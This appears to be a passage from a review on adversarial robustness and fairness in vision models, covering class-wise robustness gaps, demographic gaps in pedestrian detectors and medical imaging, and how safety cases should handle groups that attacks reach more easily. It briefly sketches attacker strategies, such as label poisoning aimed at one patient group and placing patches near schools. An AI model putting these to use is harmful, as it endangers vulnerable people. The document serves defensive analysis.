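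*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) tries to even out both how easily an attack moves images out of each class and which classes it moves them into. For example, an attack on a cat image usually makes the model label it a dog, because that is the easiest change to make. The paper reports a significant improvement in fairness between classes, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory.

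Other methods concentrate on the worst class:

minimise over θ the maximum of Rₖ(θ) over all classes k

Here Rₖ is the average loss on attacked images of class k. Zhi and colleagues use a less extreme version, in which the software finds the class weights that make the total loss as large as possible without straying too far from equal weights. With a suitable measure of how far the weights have strayed, and as long as no weight reaches zero, the quantity to minimise works out as:

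average of Rₖ + √( ρ × variance of Rₖ )

A larger ρ allows more unequal weights. Because the formula gives the worst-case weights directly, training can adjust the weights and the network together. Zhi and colleagues report that their method performs better than earlier methods on several datasets.

*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) tabulates how often attacked images from each class are misclassified as each of the others. It uses the table's spectral norm, a measure of how large its entries are overall, to derive an upper limit on the worst class's error, and adds that norm to the training loss. *GF-Score* (2026) measures the gap in robustness between classes in a finished model without attacking or retraining it, so a developer could use it to check whether any of these remedies is necessary.

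Results for the worst class are unreliable when there are few test images per class. CIFAR-100 has 100 per class, so if every class had a true robust accuracy of 25%, the worst would typically score about 15% by chance alone. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* therefore reports the average of the worst 10% of classes on that dataset.

### Levelling down

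A gap also closes when the stronger group gets worse, which critics call levelling down. Benz and colleagues reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 by repeatedly raising the weight of classes with below-average accuracy and lowering the weight of the others. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 percentage points, but overall robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so the other nine classes must have lost an average of about 10 points.

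Benz and colleagues also tested ordinary training with cats given 100 times the weight of any other class. Accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. They suggest that developers might want to favour pedestrians in a similar way. The detector might then miss fewer pedestrians, but it could also mistake many other objects for them and make the car brake unnecessarily.

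Levelling down also occurred in Rivas and Frank's study. They used adversarial training with a limit on the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners, and one setting halved that difference. In the linear model, the share of men predicted to be high earners fell by 8.4 percentage points, while the share of women rose by only 0.9. Among actual high earners, the share the model correctly identified fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 for women. If a bank used these predictions to approve loans, it would narrow the gap mostly by refusing more men.

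Like the gap penalty that Nanda and colleagues tried, Ma and colleagues' method can reward narrowing the gap by making the better-off group worse. It adds the variance between classes to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ. If two groups have robust errors of 20% and 60% and λ is 5, treating these errors as losses gives a total of 0.40 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.60. If the first group's error rises to 30% and the second's stays at 60%, the total falls to 0.45 + 5 × 0.0225 ≈ 0.56, although neither group is safer. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the average mostly held steady, but the gap shrank only slightly.

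Objectives based on the worst class neither reward nor prevent levelling down, because making the stronger group weaker leaves the maximum loss unchanged. Zhi and colleagues' method gives some protection as long as every class keeps some weight, because the total loss then rises whenever any class gets worse.

Making one group weaker without helping another can't reduce the harm from attacks, even if the attacker always picks the weakest group, but trading robustness between groups might. In the experiment by Benz and colleagues, cats gained 7 points and the other classes lost about 93 in total. If attackers target every class equally often, this trade reduces total harm only if an error on a cat is more than 13 times as harmful as an error on any other class. A ratio that high might be reasonable if the class that gained were pedestrians. If attackers target only the weakest class, as Benz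 and colleagues warn they might, the gain for that class matters more and the losses elsewhere matter less.

A developer can guard against levelling down by setting a minimum robust accuracy for every group and comparing each group's results before and after the change. Rivas and Frank recommend a similar approach, setting both a minimum for performance and a maximum for the gap between groups. The minimum is needed because a model that protected nobody could still stay within the maximum gap.

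## Which road users and patients might be less protected?

Pedestrian detectors miss children nearly twice as often as adults, and several diagnostic models miss disease more often in some patient groups than in others. These differences occur even without an attacker. Whether attacks also succeed more often against the same people is a separate question.

A search of the research literature in each field found no study that directly measures whether attacks threaten some road users or patients more than others, though such studies may exist. For example, it found none that compares the shares of children and adults that a given patch hides from a detector, or the shares of women and men whose diagnosis a given perturbation changes. The attacks on face datasets described earlier involved neither roads nor scans, and *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) expressly left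 out adversarial noise. For now, anyone who claims such a difference has to infer it from ordinary performance.

### Children, women and low light

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 24 leading detectors of the time. All of them missed a larger share of children than of adults. The difference in miss rates between the sexes was not statistically significant.

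Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, repeated the comparison with eight deep learning detectors and 8,311 street images. Two people independently labelled the apparent age and gender of the pedestrians, and a third helped settle disagreements. A detector found a pedestrian if its box overlapped the true one by more than 50%, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians it did not find. These are averages over the eight detectors:

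| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Male | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Female | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The difference in miss rates between women and men appeared almost entirely at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women. Rain raised the miss rate for every group but hardly changed the gaps between groups.

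Better detectors did not narrow the relative gap between children and adults. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, five times the adult rate. PRNet missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children, 1.4 times the adult rate. A carmaker that switched from PRNet to Faster R-CNN would protect both groups better, but children's risk of being missed would rise relative to adults'.

Li and colleagues suggest that size explains much of the gap, since children fill smaller boxes and detectors struggle with small objects. The gap remained when they removed up to 80% of the adults from the test. This rules out an excess of adults in the test images as the cause, but an excess in the training images could still contribute. The night-time figure for children is the least certain, because the one dataset filmed entirely at night contained only 68 children.

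### Skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) reported the best-known result on skin tone in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They divided pedestrians in BDD100K, an American driving dataset, into two groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors developed to predict how easily skin burns. They then tested eight detectors trained on general photographs. They measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it makes false detections.

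Average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people when a detector's box had to overlap the true one by at least 75%. At 50% overlap, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. A less accurate box could matter if a car uses it to estimate how far away someone is, though it may still be enough to make the car brake.

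Li and colleagues used the 50% rule and also found almost no average difference, although three of their four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often than darker-skinned people, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The numbers of people in each group exactly match those in the training images that Wilson and colleagues had labelled, so this is not an independent replication.

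The main test in 2019 was also small, with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the darker-skinned group's score could be off by as much as 17 points, more than the gap itself. Confirming a gap of five points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. However, the researchers saw the same pattern on the larger training set and with many training settings, so chance is a less likely explanation.

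Some later papers report these results inaccurately. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, mention 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. In the 2019 results, 2.8 points is one detector's gap over all hours. At night, that detector did better on darker-skinned people, though the night data included only 15 of them. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) states that Li and colleagues found that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often and that gender has no effect, but the current version of Li and colleagues' paper supports neither claim.

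Wilson and colleagues also tried giving darker-skinned people three times the weight in training. At 75% overlap, one detector's score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap shrank only slightly, from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points, but neither group's score fell.

### Posture and object class

Pedestrian detectors miss people more often in some postures, so anyone can be less protected for a few seconds. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and found that the detectors were more likely to miss people with parallel legs, with straight elbows, or seen from the side. The side view matters most for safety because a person crossing in front of a car usually appears in profile. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head. For one detector, ALFNet,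 a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by about 29 percentage points and a hidden left eye by about 4.5.

None of these studies compares pedestrians with cyclists or cars. CIFAR-10, the source of the class gaps in the previous section, contains no cyclists or street scenes. A cyclist looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a bicycle, so an attack might easily turn one label into another. The harm would depend on what the car did next. It should stop for either, but with the wrong label it might misjudge how fast the person was moving, and it would do worse if it detected nothing at all.

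### Under-diagnosis

In medicine, researchers usually compare true positive rates, the share of patients with a condition whom the model identifies. *CheXclusion* (2020) compares these rates for chest X-ray models. In one large dataset, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates averaged 22.6 percentage points across diagnoses. Hispanic patients were most often at a disadvantage and white patients most often at an advantage. In a combined dataset, the average gap was 21.5 points between age groups and 4.5 points between the sexes. Chance may exaggerate these gaps when some groups are small, as it does for the worst class on CIFAR-100.

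Part of such a gap can also come from who is in the test data. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) found differences by race and sex in two chest X-ray datasets, but they partly disappeared after the researchers corrected for differences in the patients and in how common the disease was. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) cites earlier work in which models often did worse on groups with fewer training images.

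Summary measures such as AUROC can hide under-diagnosis. In *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) point out that Black and white patients often have similar AUROCs in radiology benchmarks. But when a hospital sets one threshold for everyone, the model finds disease less often in Black patients and raises more false alarms for white patients.

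Suppose, for example, that a model diagnoses disease whenever its score is above zero. In group A, scores average +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, every score is half a point lower. The AUROC is 92% in both groups, because the model separates sick from healthy equally well in each. But it detects 84% of the sick patients in group A and only 69% in group B.

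*Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (Shoby, Palmer and Kurian, 2026) proposes a mechanism for such a shift. In a network trained on skin images, some of the internal features that responded most strongly to disease also responded to images from older men, whether or not the men were ill. This raised older men's scores, while a similar overlap lowered younger women's. Adding a penalty that spreads the evidence for disease over more features reduced the gap in true positive rate between men and women from 12.0 to 0.7 percentage points without reducing the AUROC. On a smaller set of retinal scans, the method narrowed the gaps less and reduced the AUROC by three points.

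### Equal averages, unequal patients

Closing the gap between group averages may still leave some patients with poor results. Suppose a model outlines tumours with a Dice score of 0.80 for every patient at one hospital. At another, it scores 0.85 for nine patients in ten and 0.35 for the tenth. Both hospitals average 0.80, but radiotherapy planned from the worst outlines could miss much of the tumour.

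In *DuetMoE*, Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore report both group averages and results for the worst-served patients within each group. One version of their training method resembles the class weighting of Zhi and colleagues but gives more weight to the patients with the largest errors within each group. Compared with the best earlier methods, their methods reduced the gap between hospital averages by up to 30.7% and raised the 25th percentile of patients' Dice scores by up to 11.5 points across several datasets. Tian, Park and colleagues did not test any of the models under attack. A robustness audit could use the same measures, since an average distance to the boundary can also hide a few patients who are very close to it.

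### Attacks aimed at one group of patients

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, simulated an attacker who targets one group of patients by tampering with the labels of training images. The attacker marks some of the group's pneumonia cases as healthy, and the model learns to overlook pneumonia in that group. Because this attack poisons the training data, the study does not show how easily changes to the group's images could fool a model after training.

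The team used 26,684 chest X-rays and targeted 17 groups defined by sex, age or both. They measured each group's vulnerability as the slope of a curve showing how far its miss rate rises above the overall rate as the share of false labels grows. The slope was 3.91 for women and 3.59 for men. By age, it was highest for patients under 20, at 3.85, and lowest for those aged 40 to 60, at 0.94. Among patients under 20, it was 3.16 for males and −0.18 for females, so the attack did not raise the miss rate for females in that age group relative to the overall rate. The slopes rank the groups but do not show how many more patients the model would miss.

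Kulkarni and colleagues report that overall performance did not reveal the attack. This is plausible for a small group. If 5% of pneumonia patients belong to the group and its miss rate rises from 20% to 60%, the overall miss rate rises by only two percentage points. Women make up a much larger share of patients, so the claim is harder to believe for them. A large increase in their missed cases must raise the overall miss rate unless the model also misses fewer cases in men. The slope compares a group with the average, so it can't show that the average stayed the same.

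Tests on two outside X-ray datasets revealed the poisoned models' bias against women, with slopes of 3.18 and 3.12, but missed the bias against patients under 20 because those datasets contained no children. A hospital that tested such a model only on adults would not detect that bias before using the model on a child.

Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, tested robustness and fairness together in models that diagnose Parkinson's disease. The study is weak evidence about attacks on medical images, because it used a table of test scores and medical histories for about 1,080 people rather than scans, and its main models were decision trees and random forests rather than deep networks. The attacks were poisoning and label leakage, in which information about the correct answer gets into the inputs. The random forest's accuracy fell by 20%.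 Muhammad and colleagues also report that differences between groups by age, sex and race grew, but they describe both fairness measures as having declined. Zero is the fair value for each measure, so a decline could mean either a smaller gap or a larger one in the negative direction.

### From lower accuracy to lower robustness

Groups with lower accuracy are likely to be easier to attack as well. If a model makes many errors on a group, then in many of its correct answers for that group the two highest scores are probably close together, and a small change to the input is often enough to reverse their order. The four CIFAR-10 classes compared in the previous section fit this pattern, since they ranked in the same order (car, ship, dog, cat) by ordinary accuracy and by robust accuracy after adversarial training.

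But the distance to the decision boundary also depends on how fast a change to the image can reduce the lead. If group A has a typical lead of 2 and a rate of 10, and group B has a lead of 1 and a rate of 4, the distance is roughly 2/10 = 0.20 for group A and 1/4 = 0.25 for group B. An attacker therefore needs a larger change to fool the model on group B, even though the model's predictions for that group are less confident.

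Low accuracy can also come from confident mistakes. The vision-language models described earlier nearly always reported two kidneys in patients with a single fused kidney. An attacker has nothing to gain from altering an image that the model already gets wrong, and the rest of the group's images may be far from the decision boundary.

The attacker's goal also matters. Suppose an attacker can move any score in the earlier example by half a point. The table shows the share of sick patients the model finds and the share of healthy patients it wrongly diagnoses.

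| Group | Sick, found: no attack | Sick, found: attacked | Healthy, misdiagnosed: no attack | Healthy, misdiagnosed: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 69% | 16% | 31% |
| B | 69% | 50% | 7% | 16% |

Attacks that hide disease add 19 points of error in group B, the under-diagnosed group, and 15 in group A. Attacks that invent disease add 15 points in group A and 9 in group B. Group B would therefore be the easier target for an insurer that wanted to avoid paying for treatment, and group A for a clinic that wanted to bill for treatment.

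Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted missed pedestrians at several confidence thresholds, which allows a rough check. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 has the same effect as an attack that makes the detector drop everyone whose confidence lies between those values. For ALFNet, this raised the overall miss rate from 34.1% to 43.9%. The miss rate was already 15.1 points higher for people whose right shoulder was hidden than for those whose shoulder was visible, and this gap grew only to 15.5 points. The higher threshold therefore added misses for almost the same share of each group. Because a smaller share of the hidden-shoulder group had been detected at first, that group lost a larger share of its detected people. A real attack would not lower every score in the same way, but the check shows that a gap in ordinary performance may be a poor guide to the errors an attack would add.

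Existing data could show whether attacks succeed more often on children than on adults. Li and colleagues published their labels, which cover 591 children, and the average detector found about 330 of them. Running the same attack on the detected children and adults would measure the difference in success rate to within about five or six percentage points.

### Groups that nobody recorded

For many other groups, no such test is possible yet. Street images come with no record of people's age, sex or skin tone, so researchers have to judge these from the picture. Wilson and colleagues found that even a single annotator labelled small images inconsistently, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels (100 by 100, for example). Li and colleagues left out people less than 50 pixels tall and those who were more than slightly hidden. These comparisons therefore exclude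 many of the people who are hardest to detect.

Li and colleagues did not label skin tone in their European images, which showed so few dark-skinned people. They also judged that disability and old age were too hard to identify reliably from a car's camera, so they have no results for wheelchair users or the elderly.

Wrong group labels usually make a gap between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and 10% of each is labeled as the other, a true gap of 20 percentage points will appear as 16.

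Hospitals generally know their patients' age and sex, but the datasets that developers use may omit this information. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that missing demographic records make a biased model harder to detect. An attacker may not need these records, because earlier research found that networks can predict a patient's demographic group from the image itself. Muhammad and colleagues sensibly kept age, sex and race out of their model's inputs but retained them to check its results. But they had so few patients from minority groups that they divided race into only "White" and "Non-White".

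Software can also find the groups. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted skin images into seven clusters by appearance, without demographic labels. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the six clusters where it could be calculated. The clusters matched age and sex only weakly, yet training to equalise performance across the clusters also narrowed the average gap between demographic groups for most of the methods tested.

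Masroor and colleagues support this with a proof that no demographic group can have a higher average loss than the worst cluster. The proof applies only if each group consists of whole clusters, but all seven clusters contained both men and women, so it gives no guarantee for either sex. A developer would still need some demographic labels to check the result.

Site and equipment are easier to record, because a DICOM file normally names the hospital and the scanner. Tian and colleagues grouped scans by hospital in two of their tests. One test used 301 prostate scans from three centres, but the two smaller centres contributed only 70 and 71. With so few patients, a difference in attack success between those two centres would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points if both rates were near 50%.

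A gap between hospitals also has several possible causes, because hospitals differ in their patients as well as their machines. Comparing two scanners on similar patients within one hospital would help separate these causes.

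## How would uneven robustness change the case that a system is safe?

A system can meet a limit on average attack success while one group remains far easier to attack. If attackers can choose their targets, the average is a poor guide to the harm they could do. Testing every group separately gives better evidence, but it takes many more tests, and the developer still has to decide how high a rate of successful attacks to accept for the most vulnerable group.

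### From claim to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and developers of automotive and medical systems have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case is valid. It also notes the criticism that safety cases can create false confidence, because they are hard to write well and hard to review. But *Artificial intelligence in health care* points out that writing the argument down exposes hidden assumptions, which reviewers can question.

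Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete example. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, and the safety case covers the component that recognises pedestrians. They used AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) developed at the University of York. In outline, the case runs as follows:

1. The main claim is that the car brakes if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian.
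2. Two hazards could make the claim false: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something else.
3. Each hazard leads to numerical requirements. For example, the component may miss pedestrians in no more than 7% of images within 50 metres, and may make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
4. The evidence includes tests on about 209,000 simulated images that the developers had not used to build the model. The miss rate was 3.2%, and there were 0.15 false detections per 1,000 images.
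5. The scope is a country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

SMIRK met the limit on false detections only with an anomaly filter, a second network that rejects images unlike those in the training data. The filter also rejected some images of people, which raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The final test used three simulated figures, and the published counts imply that about 2,600 of these misses were of one man, a construction worker. He appeared in roughly 30,700 images within that distance, so his miss rate was about 8.5%, above the 7% limit that the component met on average.

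Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome group and confirmed that the requirements held for them, with a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. They did not publish the same check for the man. His result isn't evidence that SMIRK fails on men in general, because in an earlier test the component missed a different male figure about as rarely as a female one. The filter was trained on three figures in ordinary clothes, so it may have classified a construction worker's clothing as anomalous.

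No attacker was involved, and Borg and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of the safety case because the standard they followed excludes them. But the filter could also help an attacker. SMIRK ignores an object in all later frames once the filter rejects it, so a patch that triggered the filter once might prevent the car from braking at all.

### Adding an attacker to the argument

A developer could extend SMIRK's safety case to cover attacks. The table sketches that extension and a safety case for a hospital triage tool that moves head scans with a suspected bleed to the front of the reading queue.

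| Part of the case | Pedestrian detector | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car brakes in time for anyone in its path | No patient with a bleed waits longer than the hospital's limit |
| Scope | Stated roads, speeds, light and weather | Stated scanners and patients; a radiologist eventually reads every scan |
| Main hazard | A missed pedestrian | A false "normal" that delays the reading |
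| Ordinary evidence | Miss rates on new images; braking tests | Miss rates on new scans; measured waiting times |
| Robustness claim | A patch rarely hides a person for long enough to delay braking | An altered scan rarely moves a bleed down the queue unnoticed |
| Assumed attacker | Can place a patch of limited size in the street, but can't reach the car's software | Can alter a stored scan within a stated budget, but can't forge its hash |

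The robustness claim depends on the assumptions in the last row. Those assumptions should also state whether the attacker has the model's weights, how many attempts the attacker can make and whether the attacker can choose the victim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes "defeaters", written challenges to a step in an argument. For the triage tool, one defeater might be that a hospital employee can alter a scan before the scanner computes the hash.

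Traffic sign recognition needs a similar case, but with separate claims for hiding and appearing attacks.

The case that the triage system is safe can't rest on the model alone. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* notes that demonstrating the safety of the AI function doesn't fully cover how clinicians interact with it. If the hospital guarantees that someone reads every head scan within 30 minutes, a successful attack can delay a diagnosis by at most 30 minutes. The guarantee protects every group of patients, including any for whom the model is easy to fool.

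Developers can also try to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed from start to finish. Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, extends attack trees, diagrams of the steps an attacker must complete, by separating the machine learning step from the conventional ones. Suppose that an outsider has a 5% chance of getting into the hospital's network, the altered scan then has a 40% chance of fooling the model, and there is a 20% chance that no one notices. The chance of completing all three steps is

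0.05 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.4%

If the hospital will accept only 0.2%, the model's error rate under attack must fall to 20% unless another step becomes harder. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) likewise breaks down system-level targets into numerical requirements for components.

The result depends heavily on who the attacker is. An employee who already has access to the network has an 8% chance, and either attacker may be able to try again. But assuming the most capable attacker can also be misleading. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that attack research often skips the earlier steps an attacker has to complete, such as reconnaissance, during which defenders have a chance to detect the attack. A safety case can count these obstacles if it includes evidence that they work.

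### Failure rates when someone chooses the inputs

Safety engineers usually limit how often a component may fail in a given period or number of uses. For a model, the failure rate is an average over the inputs it receives:

failure rate = the sum over all inputs of (how often the input occurs × the chance of failure on it)

An attacker can change how often an input occurs. Suppose a detector always misses a pedestrian under one combination of clothing, posture and light that arises once in ten million images. This combination then causes one failure per ten million images. If someone finds and reproduces it, the detector fails every time, even though the model has not changed.

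Test plans often rely on the same assumption. Borg and colleagues identified 2,430 combinations of conditions, such as the pedestrian's appearance, speed and distance, and selected 25 so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. The car started braking in all 25 tests and avoided a collision in 23. Testing pairs is an efficient way to find faults caused by one or two conditions, but an attacker can search the other 2,405 combinations for a fault that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

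Calculations for backup systems have a related weakness if they assume that detectors make independent errors. Under that assumption, two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 will both miss the same person once in a million. But if a patch fools the first detector 90% of the time and also fools the second in 40% of those cases, both miss the person 36% of the time.

Meyers and colleagues (2023) compared attack results with failure rates from safety standards. They used two research classifiers, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested nine kinds of defence at various settings against eight attacks, using 100 images for each attack. They calculated the failure rate by dividing the number of misclassified images by the processing time in seconds. They took the permitted rates to be one failure in a million seconds where any harm is possible, and one in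 a billion where someone could die.

The worst failure rates under attack were roughly 0.1 per second for MNIST and 100 per second for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 rate is 100 million times the more lenient limit. Some defences reduced the rate under particular attacks, but none brought it near either limit.

These rates are hard to apply to a car because they depend on how fast the model processes images, while a car's camera might supply 30 images a second whatever the model's speed. A defence that halves the model's speed also halves the number of failures per second, even if it prevents no errors. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that much of the apparent improvement came from this effect, and that faster hardware would make the rate worse.

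The comparison also counts every misclassified image as a failure and assumes every image is attacked, but a car may recover from a single error, and most of its images will be unaltered. If only one image in a million were attacked, the CIFAR-10 model would still fail under attack about once every 10,000 seconds, 100 times as often as the more lenient limit allows. Ordinary errors would exceed that limit too. At 30 images a second, even the 0.04% error rate reported on unaltered MNIST digits means a mistake about every 83 seconds. The study is therefore good evidence that image classifiers can't meet such limits without other safeguards, but weaker evidence of how much attacks add to the risk in a working system.

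Testing alone could hardly prove that a system met these limits. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one per million seconds would take about 35 days of continuous operation without a failure. For one per billion seconds, it would take 95 years.

### When the average meets the limit

Suppose that a developer attacks a pedestrian detector in 1,000 test cases, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The attack makes the detector miss the person in 10% of the cases in group A and 40% of those in group B. The average is

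(90 + 40) / 1,000 = 13%

If the safety case allows a model-level attack success rate of 15%, the detector passes. But an attacker who can choose the target will succeed 40% of the time by attacking group B.

The average is the right figure only if attacks fall on the two groups in the same proportions as the test cases. If a share q of attacks targets group B, the overall success rate is

10% + 30% × q

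The detector breaks the 15% limit once q, the share of attacks that group B receives, is greater than one sixth (about 17%). Group B makes up 10% of the cases. The attacker doesn't need to identify individual members of the group. If group B were children, the attacker could put the patch near a school.

An attacker may also concentrate on group B without knowing it is weaker. Someone who tries several targets and repeats whatever works will return to group B more often. In medicine, a clinic or insurer may know each patient's age and sex and be able to choose targets directly. The average is more appropriate for an attacker who gets only one attempt and cannot influence who is affected.

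### How many tests each group needs

If an attack succeeds at a true rate r, the chance that it fails in all of n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that r is below 1%, the developer needs enough tests to make 0.99ⁿ no more than 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

About 300 tests without a successful attack are therefore enough for one group under one condition. If one attack succeeds, 473 tests are needed. Six groups and five conditions, such as daylight, night and rain, make 30 combinations, which need about 9,000 tests.

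Even then, each of the 30 bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To have 95% confidence in all of them together, the developer would need about 640 tests for each combination, or about 19,000 in total. Digital tests on this scale are easy to run if enough suitable images exist. Running 9,000 physical tests would take 1,500 hours at ten minutes each.

Current physical tests are far smaller. The tests on four production cars used three runs for each combination. If an attack fails in all three, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below 63%.

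The tests also have to be independent. SMIRK's final test included about 69,000 images of the construction worker, but they were frames from 616 simulated scenes that all used the same figure. Another 69,000 images of him would not show how well SMIRK recognises other construction workers.

A bound of this kind applies only to the attack tested. The compressed malaria model, for example, did well against a transfer attack but failed completely under PGD. Thousands more transfer attacks would have made the estimate more precise, but not relevant to the stronger attack. Certified robustness covers every attack within its budget, but the developer still needs a large enough sample from each group to estimate how many of that group's images have the guarantee.

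A 1% limit is also very hard to meet for small perturbations. The best model on the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark misclassifies about 25% of attacked images, so it would almost certainly fail within the first few tests. A developer using such a model would have to accept a higher limit or rely on safeguards outside the model.

### Choosing an acceptance rule

The developer, or whoever approves the system, has to decide what pattern of results is acceptable. One possible rule limits the average attack success rate to 15%, a second limits the rate for each group to 15%, and a third limits the gap between groups to 10 percentage points. A fourth requires that no group have a higher attack success rate than under the system being replaced, where the rates were 20% for group A and 35% for group B. The table applies each rule separately to four models, with group A again making up 90% of cases.

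| Model | Group A | Group B | Average | Worst group | Gap | No group worse than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | Pass (13%) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 2 | 12% | 30% | Pass (13.8%) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | 38% | 40% | Fail (38.2%) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | Pass (3.2%) | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The average rule needs the least evidence and gives the expected number of successful attacks when attackers don't target particular groups. It also lets good results for a large group offset poor protection of a small one, as in model 1.

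The worst-group rule is appropriate when an attacker can choose which group to target, but its result depends on how the developer defines the groups. Combining children with adults can hide a weakness, and dividing people into many small groups can make one group look weak by chance. If 30 groups all had a true rate of 10% and the developer ran 100 tests on each, the worst result would typically be about 16%, enough to fail a model that is equally robust for every group. A developer can avoid this by using the first tests to find the weakest group and then measuring that group again on new images.

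Sometimes the developer can meet the worst-group rule by limiting when or for whom the system is used. A hospital could use a triage tool only for adults and have a radiologist read children's scans first. A carmaker can disable a feature at night, but it can't keep children off the road.

A limit on the robustness gap between groups addresses unequal protection. *Fair by design* (2024) uses the same kind of structured argument to support the claim that a clinical decision system is fair, and a robustness gap could be part of the evidence. But under this limit alone, model 3 would pass and model 4 would fail, even though model 4 gives both groups the best protection, so the safety case also needs a limit on the attack success rate.

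The final rule prevents an upgrade from making one group worse off to benefit others. Model 2 passes because both groups gain, though attacks on group B still succeed 30% of the time. If the old system protected a group badly, the rule allows the new one to protect it almost as badly.

The comparison is harder when the new system replaces a person. A small perturbation that fools a model would not fool a radiologist, so almost any model would fail a comparison based only on such attacks. Comparing total harm is fairer. Suppose radiologists miss 4% of a group's bleeds, while a model misses 2% normally and 40% when attacked. If one scan in 1,000 is attacked, the model's overall miss rate is about 2.04%, and the group is still better off. If one scan in 19 is attacked, the model's miss rate rises to 4%, the same as the radiologists'.

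The strongest choice is to set a worst-group limit for groups that an attacker could realistically target and to check that total harm doesn't rise for any group. The average still helps estimate overall harm, but it shouldn't be the only condition for release.

### Monitoring and updates

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. After release, they need to check whether its assumptions still hold, including those about attackers. For example, a published attack that works with a smaller patch could invalidate the robustness claim before anyone uses the attack on a real car.

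Counting recognised attacks is a weak way to monitor safety, because many successful attacks may look like ordinary errors. The distribution of errors can be more informative. Suppose that cars normally miss one stop sign in 1,000, but six of the 200 cars that pass a particular sign miss it. If misses were independent, the chance of six or more would be less than one in ten million. The cause could be a branch across the sign rather than an attack, but someone should inspect it.

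Hospitals can monitor how often the tool fails to process a scan. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that triages prostate MRI scans, recommends manual review for cases with missing or corrupted images. The hospital should count these cases separately for each patient group, because a filter that rejects one group's scans more often could make those patients wait longer. SMIRK's filter similarly left one pedestrian less protected.

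The case study also recommends that, after an update, the hospital confirm which version it is using and check that triage results remain consistent. These checks can reveal a fault in ordinary use, but a model can lose robustness without changing any of its answers on unaltered scans.

Developers therefore need to compute new attacks when they update a model. If they reuse altered images made for the old model, the new one may look more robust only because the attacks no longer match its weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described at the start, computing the attack on a separately trained copy made the network look about 14 percentage points more robust, an error that could hide a real decline.

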